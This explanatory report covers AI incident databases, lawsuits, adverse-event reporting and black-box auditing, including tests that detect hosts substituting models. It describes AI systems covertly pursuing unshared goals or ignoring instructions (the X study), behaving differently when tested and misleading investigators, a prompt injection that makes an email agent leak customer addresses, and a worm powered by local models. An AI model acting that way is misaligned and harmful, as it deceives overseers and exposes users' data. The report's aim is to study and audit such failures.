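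Sidhu and colleagues found that none of the labeling schemes hosted by the AI Incident Database covered every incident in practice. MIT's software labels them all, and MIT reports that the software agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other. However, the pilot study in MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) compared the software with human reviewers on only ten incidents, fewer than half the number of subdomains.

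Changes in the mix of labels are also easy to misread. According to MIT, the share of incidents due to a lack of capability or robustness fell between 2021 and 2025, while systems that generate video, voices or images came to account for about half of all incidents. The share of breakdowns can fall even if AI systems break down just as often. Suppose a database records 50 breakdowns in each of two years, but deepfakes raise its total from 100 incidents to 200. The share of breakdowns then falls from 50 to 25 percent. The same caution applies to *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, an OECD paper that groups the monitor's entries into 14 themes and measures each theme's share of media coverage.

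### Estimating what both lists miss

Epidemiologists sometimes estimate the number of unrecorded cases of a disease by comparing two incomplete lists, and the same method works for incidents. Suppose list A has 200 incidents, list B has 300, and 60 appear in both. (These numbers are invented.) List A has caught 60 of the 300 incidents on list B, or 20 percent. If it catches the same share of all incidents, its 200 entries are 20 percent of the total:

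$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_A \times n_B}{m} = \frac{200 \times 300}{60} = 1{,}000$$

Here $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the sizes of the two lists, $m$ is the number of incidents on both, and $\hat{N}$ is the estimated total. The lists together contain 440 different incidents (200 + 300 − 60), so about 560 are on neither.

The method assumes that being on one list makes an incident no more likely to be on the other. AI incident databases break this assumption because they share sources. A widely reported robotaxi crash will probably appear on both lists, while an error in a benefits office that no journalist hears about will appear on neither. Shared news coverage makes the overlap too large, and because the method divides by the overlap, the estimate comes out too low. If both lists draw only on news, the 1,000 is at best an estimate of the incidents that reached the news. The calculation would give the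 same answer even if another 4,000 incidents never did.

The MIT tracker is the extreme case. All of its incidents are also in the AI Incident Database, so the formula would return the size of that database, implying that the database is complete.

Other errors push the estimate up. If the researcher recognises only 40 of the 60 shared incidents, because the databases describe them differently, the estimate rises to 1,500. Duplicate entries also raise the estimate by making the lists look longer. Anyone using the OECD monitor for this purpose would have to remove its duplicates first.

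### What news coverage leaves out

Mengesha and colleagues describe the path into a database as a series of filters. Someone must notice the harm, recognise that AI played a part, keep a record and pass it to someone who will report it. The database must then pick up the report, and the event must fit its definition. If half of the remaining cases passed each of these six filters (an invented figure), fewer than 2 percent of all cases would reach the database. Dramatic harm to an English-speaking consumer is the most likely to be recorded. Harm from a credit model that quietly penalises certain postcodes in a non-English-speaking country is unlikely to be, as are most complaints that users never take to the press.

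Self-driving cars allow a direct test of this bias, because California requires companies that test them to report every collision within ten days. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared these reports with the AI Incident Database from January 2019 to February 2025. The database recorded at most four self-driving incidents a month, and none in more than half of the months, while the state received up to 22 collision reports a month. The two series hardly moved together, with a correlation of 0.12. Shifting one series by up to six months to allow for slow reporting did not raise the correlation much.

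The comparison is somewhat unfair because the database includes events outside California and need not record every minor collision. But a reader with only the news-based count would have learned almost nothing about when collisions in California rose or fell.

Reporting delays also distort the counts. Abraham and colleagues found an average delay of 170 days for self-driving incidents, although a few very late reports can raise an average considerably. For deepfakes, the median delay since 2021 was one day. Recent months will therefore look safer than they were, especially for harms that are reported slowly. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) warns that the figures for past years keep changing. Between May and July 2026, for example, the AI Incident Database added a wrongful arrest from 2021.

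Editors' interests also affect which incidents are recorded. Atherton noticed reports of manipulated media around Kosovo's election and searched back through the local press. As a result, at least 15 of the 148 incidents added in those three months concern Kosovo. This preserved events that foreign media had largely ignored, but a ranking of countries by new incidents would have made Kosovo look like a major centre of AI harm. Atherton warns against reading the clusters this way.

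News coverage can easily leave out such warnings. Booth (2026) reported in TIME that AI incidents had risen by 50 percent a year from 2022 to 2024, a figure that comes from raw counts in the AI Incident Database. Abraham and colleagues describe how a post on the database's blog called deepfake fraud "a default business model". Four days later, a Guardian headline presented this claim as the finding of a study.

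News articles also rarely contain the evidence needed to explain a failure. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) divides the possible causes into system factors such as training, contextual factors such as the tools and information an agent had, and errors in how the agent understood or carried out its task. To tell these apart, an investigator needs activity logs, system documentation and details of the system's tools. Public databases usually lack the user's prompts, the agent's written reasoning and its browsing history, partly because this material can be sensitive.

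Even people with good access to an AI system may not be able to determine what caused an incident. When an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering in April 2025, the company could say only that several changes in combination "may have played a part."

### Collecting incidents from public posts

Researchers can also collect evidence directly from users instead of relying on news reports. For *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London searched X for posts in which users shared records of AI systems behaving against their wishes. They were looking for "scheming", which they define as the covert pursuit of goals that the system's users or developers do not share. They also counted "scheming-related" behaviour, which may meet only half of that definition, such as openly ignoring an instruction.

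The search covered 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026. A post had to mention AI, contain a word suggesting scheming or alarm, and include an image or a link to a shared chat. A cheap language model removed clearly irrelevant posts and was instructed to keep doubtful ones. Claude Opus 4.6 then read the remaining posts and their screenshots and scored the evidence from 0 to 9. A score of 5 meant that scheming-related behaviour was a more plausible explanation than an ordinary error. Finally, the team merged posts about the same incident, using software and, for 14 widely shared cases, individual review.

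| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Posts collected | 3,391,950 |
| Posts left after the first screening | 183,420 |
| Posts scoring 5 or more | 895 |
| Separate incidents | 698 |

Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold, from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last. Posts that passed the first screening rose only 1.7-fold over the same period, so more talk about scheming does not fully explain the increase. But companies also released several more-capable AI agents during these months, more people may have been using them, and users may have become better at documenting what they saw. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that their data cannot separate these explanations.

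The total of 698 is also uncertain. Nearly three quarters of the incidents (516) scored 5, the lowest passing mark, and only one scored 8. As a check, two experts rated 52 posts, and Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with their consensus slightly better than they had agreed with each other. But 52 posts are too few to reveal rare errors, which matter when nearly all the posts are irrelevant. If the model wrongly passed just one in 500 of the posts that should have failed, about 365 of the 895 passing posts would be false alarms. The true error rate is unknown, and the model may also have rejected genuine cases.

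Some of the evidence may be false or misleading. People can fake screenshots, and the team did not routinely contact those who posted them. Links to shared chats are more reliable because users cannot edit the conversation. Even a genuine record may show an agent that misunderstood its instructions rather than one with its own aims, and a model's written reasoning does not always reflect how it reached its output. Coding agents are probably over-represented because X attracts many programmers, and employees bound by confidentiality may post nothing.

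The AI Incident Database contained only a small fraction of the 698 incidents. Shaffer Shane and colleagues put this down to the biases of news coverage, but the database's rules probably explain part of the gap, since an agent that disobeys an instruction without harming anyone would not usually qualify. Posts do have advantages over news, since they can become available within minutes and many include part of the transcript, which a news summary often omits.

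### What the entries can support

Public databases are useful for showing that a type of harm exists. One well-documented case can establish that a cloned voice can persuade a parent to pay a ransom, and a bank can act on that without knowing how often it happens. After a researcher removes duplicates and weak allegations, the number of remaining cases is also a minimum for the true total.

Entries can also show where to look more closely. Abraham and colleagues found that someone who knew the industry could spot Waymo's arrival on California's roads in 2016, Cruise's deployment there in 2022 and its withdrawal in 2023 in the self-driving entries. They had already compared the database with the state's figures, so this was not a blind test. Still, a regulator who noticed such a change could ask the companies for mileage and crash records.

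Without figures on how much a system is used, the databases cannot show how risky it is. From December 2020 to November 2024, the number of self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database was roughly flat. When that number was divided by the miles driven in California, the resulting rate appeared to fall, although the decline was small enough to be due to chance. The rate could be calculated only because the state makes companies report their mileage.

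Comparisons between companies have the same problem. Suppose one chatbot has 30 recorded incidents and 100 million users, and another has 10 incidents and 10 million users. The first has three times as many incidents but less than a third as many per user. Even the per-user comparison is reliable only if journalists watch both companies equally closely and each article names the right system.

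## Harm to ordinary users and harm from open models

An AI system can seriously harm someone without any journalist hearing about it. Suppose a man asks a chatbot whether he can stop taking his blood-pressure tablets, it tells him he can, and three weeks later he has a stroke. He has the conversation on his phone, but he doesn't know which version of the model produced the answer, whether other users got the same advice, or whether the company already knew.

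### Where a harmed user can complain

The quickest way for a user to report a problem with an answer is the feedback button below it. The company can usually match the complaint to its own log of the conversation, so the report reaches the people with the best evidence. They may then fix the fault without telling the user or anyone else. According to Wei and Heim, China has required generative AI providers to give users a channel for reporting problems since August 2023, but this only guarantees that someone at the company receives the report.

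He could also write to a consumer-protection agency. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) keeps complaints in Consumer Sentinel, a database that law enforcement agencies share. FedScoop's *Consumer complaints to FTC on AI tools* reported that the database held about 200 complaints about major AI companies, including xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic. Some concerned usage limits or unanswered support requests. Others were much more serious. In one, a bereaved parent reported that ChatGPT had admitted joking about child abuse during a conversation with the parent about the child's death. The parent had deleted the conversations but kept screenshots.

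The FTC uses these complaints to choose what to investigate and to inform consumers about fraud trends, but it doesn't respond to each one. FedScoop made them public through a records request but could not verify them. Gizmodo obtained complaints about ChatGPT and mental health in the same way for *‘This Was Trauma by Simulation’*. The man's complaint would likewise contain his own account and whatever he pasted into the form, with nothing from the company.

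A regulator can demand evidence from the company. Fortune (2026) reported that several states subpoenaed OpenAI in June 2026 as part of an inquiry into user safety. But one complaint rarely leads to such an inquiry, and the answers go to the states rather than to the person who complained. According to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, New York's new law on frontier AI lets the public report incidents, but only "critical safety incidents", and one man's stroke would almost certainly not qualify.

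### The states' suits against OpenAI

Lawsuits put far more on the public record, including the examples of harm in the complaints. On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. Florida had sued in June. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) found in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the eight October complaints contain large identical passages because the states coordinated and share the same lawyers, so the complaints are not eight independent accounts of what ChatGPT does.

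The states mainly allege that OpenAI presented its products as safe when they were harmful. They allege that ChatGPT promoted, assisted or failed to discourage violence and suicide, gave dangerous medical advice, and encouraged delusions. They also accuse the company of collecting children's data without proper consent. Some allegations concern AI agents that acted against their users' intentions, and for these the states cite OpenAI's admissions about the Hugging Face breach.

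OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" but conceded that no system can be perfect, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). The company also called for industry-wide policies. According to OpenAI figures cited by Levy (2026) in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, teenagers spend an average of under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT. That average gives little information about the heaviest users, who may be the ones at risk.

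The allegations may also be out of date. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) notes that all of them may concern events before August, when OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. The states answer that the current version may be no less dangerous, and the watchdog group Common Sense Media has found that some of the new protections don't work as intended.

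These competing claims become findings only if a judge or jury rules on them, and a settlement can come first. In August, Meta settled similar claims by nearly every state, ending a trial over teenagers' social media addiction. Even a verdict against OpenAI might not establish what went wrong inside the model. The states are suing under consumer-protection laws, so they could win by proving that OpenAI misled the public, without showing why ChatGPT gave a particular answer.

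The man could also sue on his own behalf. The advocacy group Tech Justice Law and its partners filed four private suits on the same day as the states, after a dozen earlier ones. One of the new cases concerns the death of a 15-year-old, according to Tech Justice Law (2026). But people with milder injuries, or no lawyer, will seldom reach court, so court records heavily overrepresent the worst harms.

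### What discovery can reveal

Before a trial, each side can require the other to hand over relevant evidence. This process, called discovery, can reach records that users don't see, such as safety warnings, staff decisions and other people's conversations. Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* describes a suit alleging that OpenAI's automated system deactivated a man's account in August 2025 for "Mass Casualty Weapons". According to the complaint, a human reviewer judged the suspension a mistake the next day, although the chat logs named people he was targeting. His ex-girlfriend, whom he allegedly threatened, could not have seen the deactivation or the review herself, but discovery could show whether they happened.

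Copyright cases show how much a court can order a company to produce. On 5 January 2026 a federal court in New York upheld orders for OpenAI to produce 20 million ChatGPT logs with identifying details removed, according to National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026). In March a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to hand over an executive's personal journal, as Schliep (2026) reported in *OpenAI Must Produce Chat Logs, Exec Diary In Copyright MDL*. With a sample as large as the 20 million logs, experts in an injury case could estimate how often a chatbot tells people to stop their medication.

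The public may never see this evidence. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025) mentions a protective order in the copyright case, which limits what the recipients may do with the logs. Publication can require a separate legal dispute. CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reported that in December 2026 a US judge ordered the release of ChatGPT conversations with the person who killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, that February. The victims' families and the provincial government had sued OpenAI.

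OpenAI argued that the records should stay sealed, in part because federal communications privacy law covered the shooter's accounts. The judge rejected its arguments and removed most of the redactions, according to The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026). OpenAI has confirmed that it banned one of the shooter's accounts in June 2025 and that a second stayed active. The allegation that ChatGPT suggested ways around its own restrictions is unconfirmed, but readers may be able to check it against the released conversations, ten months after the shooting.

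### Who holds the logs of an open-model agent

Discovery works in these cases because one company runs the chatbot and keeps the logs. With an open-weight model, several parties may each hold part of the evidence. Suppose a furniture shop answers its email with an AI agent built on a downloaded model. A stranger sends a message containing hidden instructions, and the agent replies with the names and addresses of 300 customers.

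| Party | Part in the incident | Records it probably holds |
|---|---|---|
| Model maker | Trained the model and published its weights | Training data and test results, but nothing from the shop |
| Host | Rents out the servers that run the model | The model's inputs and outputs, if the host keeps them |
| Tool maker | Wrote the software that connects the model to the mailbox | The code, and a log of the agent's actions only if these pass through its servers |
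| Deployer (the shop) | Set up the agent and gave it access to customer data | The emails, the agent's instructions and permissions, and a full log if the shop turned logging on |
| User (a customer) | Had an address in the mailbox | Any messages that he or she received |

The customers suffer the harm but may not know the shop uses AI. The shop can find the stranger's email but may not be able to tell whether the model, the tool or its own settings made the attack possible. The model maker could warn other users of the model, but it won't learn of the incident unless somebody reports it. If the shop runs everything on its own computer, there is no host, and the shop can delete the only log.

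Open models do make an attack easier to investigate. Anyone who obtains the stranger's email and the agent's settings can download the same model and replay the attack, provided the shop did not alter the model. Outsiders can't replay an attack on a closed model once the company withdraws the version involved.

### The case for reporting beyond frontier models

Matias and Zhang wrote their October 2026 memo in response to New York's RAISE Act, which defines frontier models by the money and computing power used to train them. They argue that such thresholds miss agents, open models and smaller models that become more capable as training gets more efficient. A modest model can do much more damage with access to a mailbox and customer records than it can when it only summarises documents. Matias and Zhang would therefore judge risk by how autonomously a system acts, where people use it and which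 tools it controls.

Matias and Zhang cite an experiment from June 2026 that they consider more worrying than the Hugging Face breach. Researchers at the University of Toronto showed that publicly available models running on local computers could power a worm, a program that copies itself from device to device. This worm also changed its strategy as it spread. Such an attack would not need to involve a large developer, so it might go unreported if only large developers have a duty to report.

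They also cite the spread of agents. By early 2026 developers had released hundreds of thousands of agent tools. Half of the downloaded agents were meant for unconstrained environments, and most of those could take actions such as browsing the web or controlling a computer. Meta's agent system, Muse, quickly gained more than four million users after its September release. This evidence shows what open models can do and how widely people use agents, but not how often either causes harm, which is a reason to collect reports.

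The memo recommends reporting along the whole supply chain, so in the furniture shop's case the model maker, the host, the tool maker and the shop would all take part. It calls for common standards for incident reports and for the analysis that follows. Without them, the shop and the host could describe the same leak in ways that nobody could compare. Matias and Zhang also warn that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding some of its outputs, can encourage models to mislead testers and investigators, and that no reliable remedy exists. Investigators would therefore need to check an agent's own explanation of the leak against the logs.

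Because the RAISE Act gives some parties reasons to avoid reporting, Matias and Zhang want infrastructure that makes reporting easier, along with strong rules on conflicts of interest. Easier reporting would help the shop, but it wouldn't lead someone who wrote a worm to report it. Reports of malicious uses would have to come from victims and from the people who run the affected networks.

A regulator can apply a threshold based on training before release, and it falls on companies that can afford to comply, whereas a test based on autonomy and tools could cover millions of small businesses. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues (2025), in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, warn that overly broad duties can discourage participation or overwhelm an agency with poor reports. They would start by requiring core AI developers, who know most about how their systems fail, to report a few severe types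 of event, and would let users report the rest voluntarily. Placing the duty on developers works for the chatbot that advised the man about his tablets, but the maker of an open model may know less about a failure than the shop does.

### Adverse-event reporting

Gailmard and colleagues base their proposal on the adverse event reporting systems that medicine has used for decades. An adverse event is a harm that follows the use of a drug or device, whether or not the product caused it. The US system grew out of disasters. More than 100 people died after taking Elixir Sulfanilamide, a drug its maker had sold without safety testing, and in 1938 Congress began to require evidence of safety before sale. In 1962 it required companies to report adverse reactions to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

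If a patient's liver fails after she starts a new drug, she or her doctor can voluntarily report it to the FDA. The law requires the manufacturer to report adverse events. The FDA makes the data public, and doctors who report voluntarily have some protection from civil liability. Agency staff sort events by how serious and unexpected they are, and can issue warnings or recalls if an investigation confirms a danger.

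Analysts find suspicious patterns by comparing proportions. Suppose liver failure appears in 40 of 1,000 reports about one drug, and in 1,000 of 100,000 reports about all other drugs (the numbers are invented). The proportional reporting ratio is

$$\frac{40/1{,}000}{1{,}000/100{,}000} = \frac{4\%}{1\%} = 4$$

If liver failure is four times as common in reports about one drug as in reports about others, that is a reason to investigate. The comparison doesn't require knowing how many people take the drug. The same method would be useful for chatbots, because their makers publish few usage figures. An agency could compare how often reports about each chatbot mention harm from medical advice.

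Such a system would also require the company to pass on the man's report if he described his stroke through the feedback button, and his doctor could file another. The doctor's report matters because patients don't always connect the harm to the chatbot. Wei and Heim cite an emergency-room study in which healthcare staff identified the most new incidents, while patients, families and hospital risk managers found some that staff had not reported. Gailmard and colleagues suggest using existing agencies where possible, so AI failures in medical devices would go to the FDA. But a general chatbot may not count as a medical device, so the man's report might need a new recipient.

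Gailmard and colleagues note that systems relying on voluntary reports may miss events and receive incomplete information, even when they protect the people who report from liability. Chatbot users may be especially unlikely to report. Someone whom a chatbot has drawn into a delusion may not feel harmed, and others may be ashamed of having trusted it. The roughly 200 complaints to the FTC came when ChatGPT alone had about 700 million weekly users worldwide. Publicity can also distort the figures, because news of a lawsuit against one chatbot may prompt more reports about it and make it look worse than its rivals.

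A report also does not prove what caused the harm. If one adult in 1,000 has a stroke each year, 100,000 of 100 million chatbot users will have one even if chatbots have no effect. Some of those people will have asked a chatbot about their health shortly before. The man's log can show that the chatbot told him to stop his tablets, but not whether he would have stopped anyway.

Drug companies can test whether a drug causes an effect by giving it to some patients and a placebo to others, but nobody could ethically run such a trial with dangerous advice. Repeated black-box tests could at least show how often the chatbot gives the answer the man received, if the company still offers the version he used.

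## Testing a model only through its interface

### Replaying a reported failure

If the company still offers the version of the chatbot that told the man he could stop taking his tablets, an investigator with black-box access can send it the same question. If it gives the same dangerous advice, she has confirmed his report without the company's help. If the advice is safe, she has learned very little, because a language model's output is partly random.

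Repeating the question helps, but slowly. Suppose the bad answer appears in 0.5 percent of runs. Each run then has a 99.5 percent chance of going well, and the chance of seeing at least one failure in 100 independent runs is

$$1 - 0.995^{100} \approx 39\%$$

The investigator would therefore miss a real fault about 61 percent of the time. She would need about 598 replays for a 95 percent chance of seeing it. A company that tries the question 20 times and replies "we could not reproduce it" may be honest, but it had less than a one-in-ten chance of seeing the failure. Even a fault this rare matters, because if 10,000 people a day ask a similar question, about 50 get the bad answer.

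The replay must also match what the chatbot received. The man may have asked his question after 40 messages about dizziness and the price of his prescription. An investigator who types in only the last message tests a different input, and perhaps one that is much easier to answer correctly.

### What a clean test can promise

After a run of tests with no failures, the investigator can still work out how high the failure rate might be. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of $n$ clean trials in a row is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5 percent and solving for $p$ gives, for large $n$,

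$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a model goes through $n$ independent tests without a failure, the rule of three puts the 95 percent upper bound on its failure rate at $3/n$. If the true rate were higher, $n$ tests without a failure would happen less than 5 percent of the time.

| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day this allows at a million uses |
|---|---|---|
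| 100 | About 3% | 30,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

If a tester runs 3,000 trials without a failure, the model could still be failing 1,000 times a day, or not at all.

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. A tester who sends 30 questions 100 times each learns much more about those 30 than about the millions of others that people ask. The bound does not apply to attackers, who choose their inputs to cause failures. The calculation also assumes that every failure is recognised. If the grading software misses half of the bad answers, the upper bound doubles to $6/n$.

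### What the tester cannot see

The model behind an interface can change without notice. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes more than four months of hourly checks on 189 endpoints (addresses where a provider serves a model to other software). The checks found 37 suspected changes at seven of the ten providers. When the researchers asked about earlier suspected changes, two providers, Lambda and Nebius AI, replied that they could not share details. Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

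Those checks relied on word probabilities, which many interfaces do not return. A newer method, described in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026), needs only the output text. It finds prompts whose answers shift sharply when the model changes even slightly, then sends them repeatedly. This costs about a thirtieth as much as the next best text-only method. But the method shows only that something changed, and if nobody was tracking the chatbot when the man asked about his tablets, an investigator has no earlier baseline to compare it with. According to *Silent Updates* (2026), the model that a company describes in its compliance documents may also not be the one its customers receive.

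Testing is also harder because companies often put their own hidden text, called a system prompt, ahead of the user's message, and filter what goes in and comes out. Casper and colleagues point out that a black-box tester cannot study these filters separately from the model. If a chatbot refuses a dangerous request, the tester doesn't know whether the model refused or a filter caught the answer. This matters if the same model also runs in another product without the filter. She can also miss a fault caused by an app's system prompt, because it may disappear when she queries the model through the interface for programmers.

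Many models write out reasoning before they answer, but companies often show users only a summary of it, or nothing. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) proposes an audit that uses only these summaries, since outsiders typically have no control over the prompts or the internal logging. A summary can leave out the step that would explain a failure. Even full access to the reasoning may not be enough in future. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report for the UK's AI Security Institute that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than expected.

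A model may also behave differently when its input looks like a test. Matias and Zhang warn that training can encourage models to mislead testers. Suppose (with invented numbers) that a model fails in 1 percent of real uses but never fails when it detects a test, and that it detects 95 percent of tests. A tester who runs 3,000 trials should expect 1.5 failures and has a 22 percent chance of seeing none. If she sees none, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.1 percent, a tenth of the true rate. More trials of the same kind would not correct this bias. She would need trials that the model cannot tell apart from ordinary use.

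Some models have no public interface. Anthropic decided in early 2026 not to release its Mythos model to the public, as the research organisation FAR.AI recounts in *AViD Workshop 2026*. Developers also run new models internally before release. If such a model causes an incident, outsiders can't replay it unless the developer lets them.

### Which model is answering?

An investigator also has to check that the interface serves the advertised model. Many companies host models made by others, and a host can save money by quietly running a compressed copy or a cheaper substitute. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats this as a standard statistical question of whether two sets of answers come from the same distribution.

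The auditor collects about ten answers to each of 20 to 25 prompts from the service. She collects the same number from the published weights, running on a computer she trusts. In the main experiments the prompts were fragments of Wikipedia articles for the model to continue. She then takes pairs of answers to the same prompt and counts the positions at which they have the same character. If $a$ is the average count for two answers from the trusted copy, $b$ for two answers from the service, and $c$ for one of each, the test measures

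$$D = a + b - 2c$$

If the same model wrote all the answers, the three averages should be about equal and $D$ should be close to zero. In a made-up example, $a$ and $b$ are both 12 and $c$ is 9, so $D$ is 6. The auditor can test whether chance could explain a value that high by shuffling the answers between the two sets many times and recalculating $D$ after each shuffle. If fewer than 5 percent of the shuffles produce a value at least that large, she concludes that the service differs from the published model.

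In simulations, the test had a median power of 77.4 percent, meaning it detected a typical alteration about three times in four. The alterations included compression and watermarking (a hidden statistical pattern that marks text as machine-made). Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints at nine companies that served Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, and flagged 11. Each audit cost less than a dollar. All of Perplexity's endpoints failed, and one differed from Meta's weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different model, did. Every endpoint passed at Together AI, which Liang co-founded. The paper discloses this connection, and the team did not share the research with any of the providers before publication.

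A flagged endpoint is different but not necessarily worse. On a coding task, the size of the difference explained only about 39 percent of the variation in accuracy gaps.

Later methods tried to make the test harder to evade. A dishonest host could recognise an auditor's unusual prompts and send only those to the genuine model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) therefore requires a test to resist such hosts, as well as to be accurate and use few queries. Its test ranks each answer from the service among answers that the auditor generates from the claimed weights. If the service is running those weights, every rank is equally likely.

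Honest hosts choose their own settings for randomness, penalise repeated words and add system prompts, usually without documenting any of this. According to *CertClaim* (2026), both of these tests compare the service with the claimed model in a single configuration, so an honest host's settings can look like a substitution. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares which tools a model chooses when it works as an agent, rather than the text it writes. The test caught every substitution in 630 pairs of models, but wrongly flagged 7 percent of honest services that had added a system prompt.

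*API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, addresses a harder case, in which a host sends only some requests to a cheaper model. The method scores each answer by how unlikely the claimed model would be to write it. An honest host's settings tend to shift all the scores together, so the method first adjusts for a general shift. It then counts the remaining outliers and compares that number with the counts from the genuine model under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations.

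The method's false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9 percent on 26 honest endpoints. In 13 of 16 settings, it had at least a 69 percent chance of detecting a host that replaced a tenth of its answers, using 200 requests that cost less than 16 cents. Adapted versions of Gao's test and the rank test never detected this substitution when calibrated against the same range of honest configurations, though the comparison comes from the method's own developers.

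The test never detected a 10 percent substitution, even with 400 requests, when the substitute was the previous release of the same model, served from the developer's own platform with ordinary user settings. An investigator could easily face this situation if a company moved its users gradually from one version to the next.

These methods need the weights of the claimed model, so outsiders cannot use them in this form on closed models such as the one behind ChatGPT. They can, however, compare a reseller with the company's official interface. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports such a comparison for "shadow APIs", unofficial services that sell access to well-known models, often in countries where the developer does not offer it. The team found 17 of these services in the code behind 187 academic papers and tested 24 endpoints at three of them. Eleven of the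 endpoints failed a fingerprint check, which compares answers to specially designed prompts with the answers of known models. On a set of medical exam questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84 percent through the official interface and about 37 percent through all three resellers.

Zhang and colleagues caution that a fingerprint match is evidence of a model's identity but does not prove it, and that a service may switch models after passing once. Their results matter for incident investigations because a user who reports dangerous medical advice from "Gemini" may have used a reseller that was running a different model, in which case Google would have no log of the conversation.

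### The case for deeper access

Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that access to a model's interface is not enough for a rigorous audit. Much of their argument is that a black-box tester can prove a failure exists by producing it, but no number of queries can prove that none exists unless she makes assumptions about the inputs she didn't try. The rule of three depends on such an assumption. Ordinary test sets are also poor at finding backdoors, which are hidden triggers that switch on unwanted behaviour, because they are unlikely to include the trigger.

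Black-box results can also mislead, because a system may pass a simple statistical test for discrimination even though its internal reasoning is biased. A tester who finds a failure can offer the company little more than the failing example, which gives few clues to the cause.

An auditor with access to the weights can look for the cause of a model's behavior. Casper and colleagues describe a chatbot that might tailor its answers to a user's politics. A black-box tester can only compare its answers to self-described liberals and conservatives. An auditor who can see the model's internal computations can train a simple program to predict the user's politics from them. If the program fails, that is stronger evidence than similar answers alone that the chatbot does not tailor its answers.

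Access to a model's weights also helps researchers develop better attacks. Some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 began as white-box attacks on open models, which researchers then tried on the closed ones. This partly weakens the case for opening closed models, because outsiders can use an open model's internals instead. But this method will miss weaknesses that the open model does not share.

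Inspecting training data can reveal problems that neither querying a model nor examining its weights would reliably show. Researchers who examined widely used datasets found child-abuse material that others had overlooked.

The argument for deeper access is strongest for attacks, fine-tuning and documents, where such access already helps auditors. It is weaker when it depends on the hope that auditors will understand a model's computations well enough to rule out failures, which Casper and colleagues acknowledge is not yet possible for large models.

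By contrast, *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that black-box tests work on any kind of model and carry less risk of leaks. An interface may be all an investigator needs to check whether a chatbot gives a certain piece of advice. But the paper leaves open when stronger access is necessary, so the two positions are closer than they first appear. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to state what access they had, so that readers don't mistake a clean black-box test for a full inspection.

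### Why companies refuse

Companies fear theft above all, because a competitor or criminal who steals the weights has the whole model, and the company cannot take it back. Casper and colleagues explain that sharing a small subset of the weights is unlikely to do much harm, but that certain combinations of weights and internal signals could let someone reconstruct the model. Sharing logs raises privacy concerns because they contain other people's conversations, including medical questions like the man's. Companies also want to protect trade secrets such as their training methods and data sources.

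All three reasons are legitimate, but they do not justify refusing every request. Staff already have access to much of this material, and AI companies regularly recruit one another's researchers. Casper and colleagues suggest that employees may be more likely than auditors to carry know-how to a competitor. In 2021, Google told EU lawmakers that there would "always be better methods" than direct access to source code, such as testing inputs and outputs, a claim that Casper and colleagues call unsubstantiated.

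Companies also have less public-spirited motives for secrecy. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) notes that publishing risks could expose a company to lawsuits, and that copyright cases discourage disclosure of training data. Better security would not remove these motives, because a company that fears what an auditor will find has a reason to refuse access even if nothing can leak.

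### Ways to let outsiders in

**Secure on-site access** means that the auditor works at the company's premises, on its machines, and leaves without a copy of the weights. Nuclear inspection is a precedent, with more than 300 experts from about 80 countries inspecting facilities for the International Atomic Energy Agency. On-site work suits incident investigations well because the auditor can examine the model and the logs and talk to the staff who handled the event. But it is expensive, and the company can control what the auditor sees. Casper and colleagues doubt that non-disclosure agreements would bind visitors as effectively as employees without some external legal structure.

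**Controlled remote access** keeps the model on the company's servers but lets the auditor run her own analyses there. OpenAI offered a limited version when it let customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 without seeing its weights. In a fuller version, the auditor could develop her tests on a mock model and mock data, then submit them for the company to run on the real model. This is cheaper than travel and could serve many auditors at once. But designing an interface that is both flexible and secure remains a research problem, and companies and auditors will disagree about which requests are too dangerous. Casper and colleagues propose a process for settling these disputes. The auditor also has to trust that the company ran her tests on the model in question.

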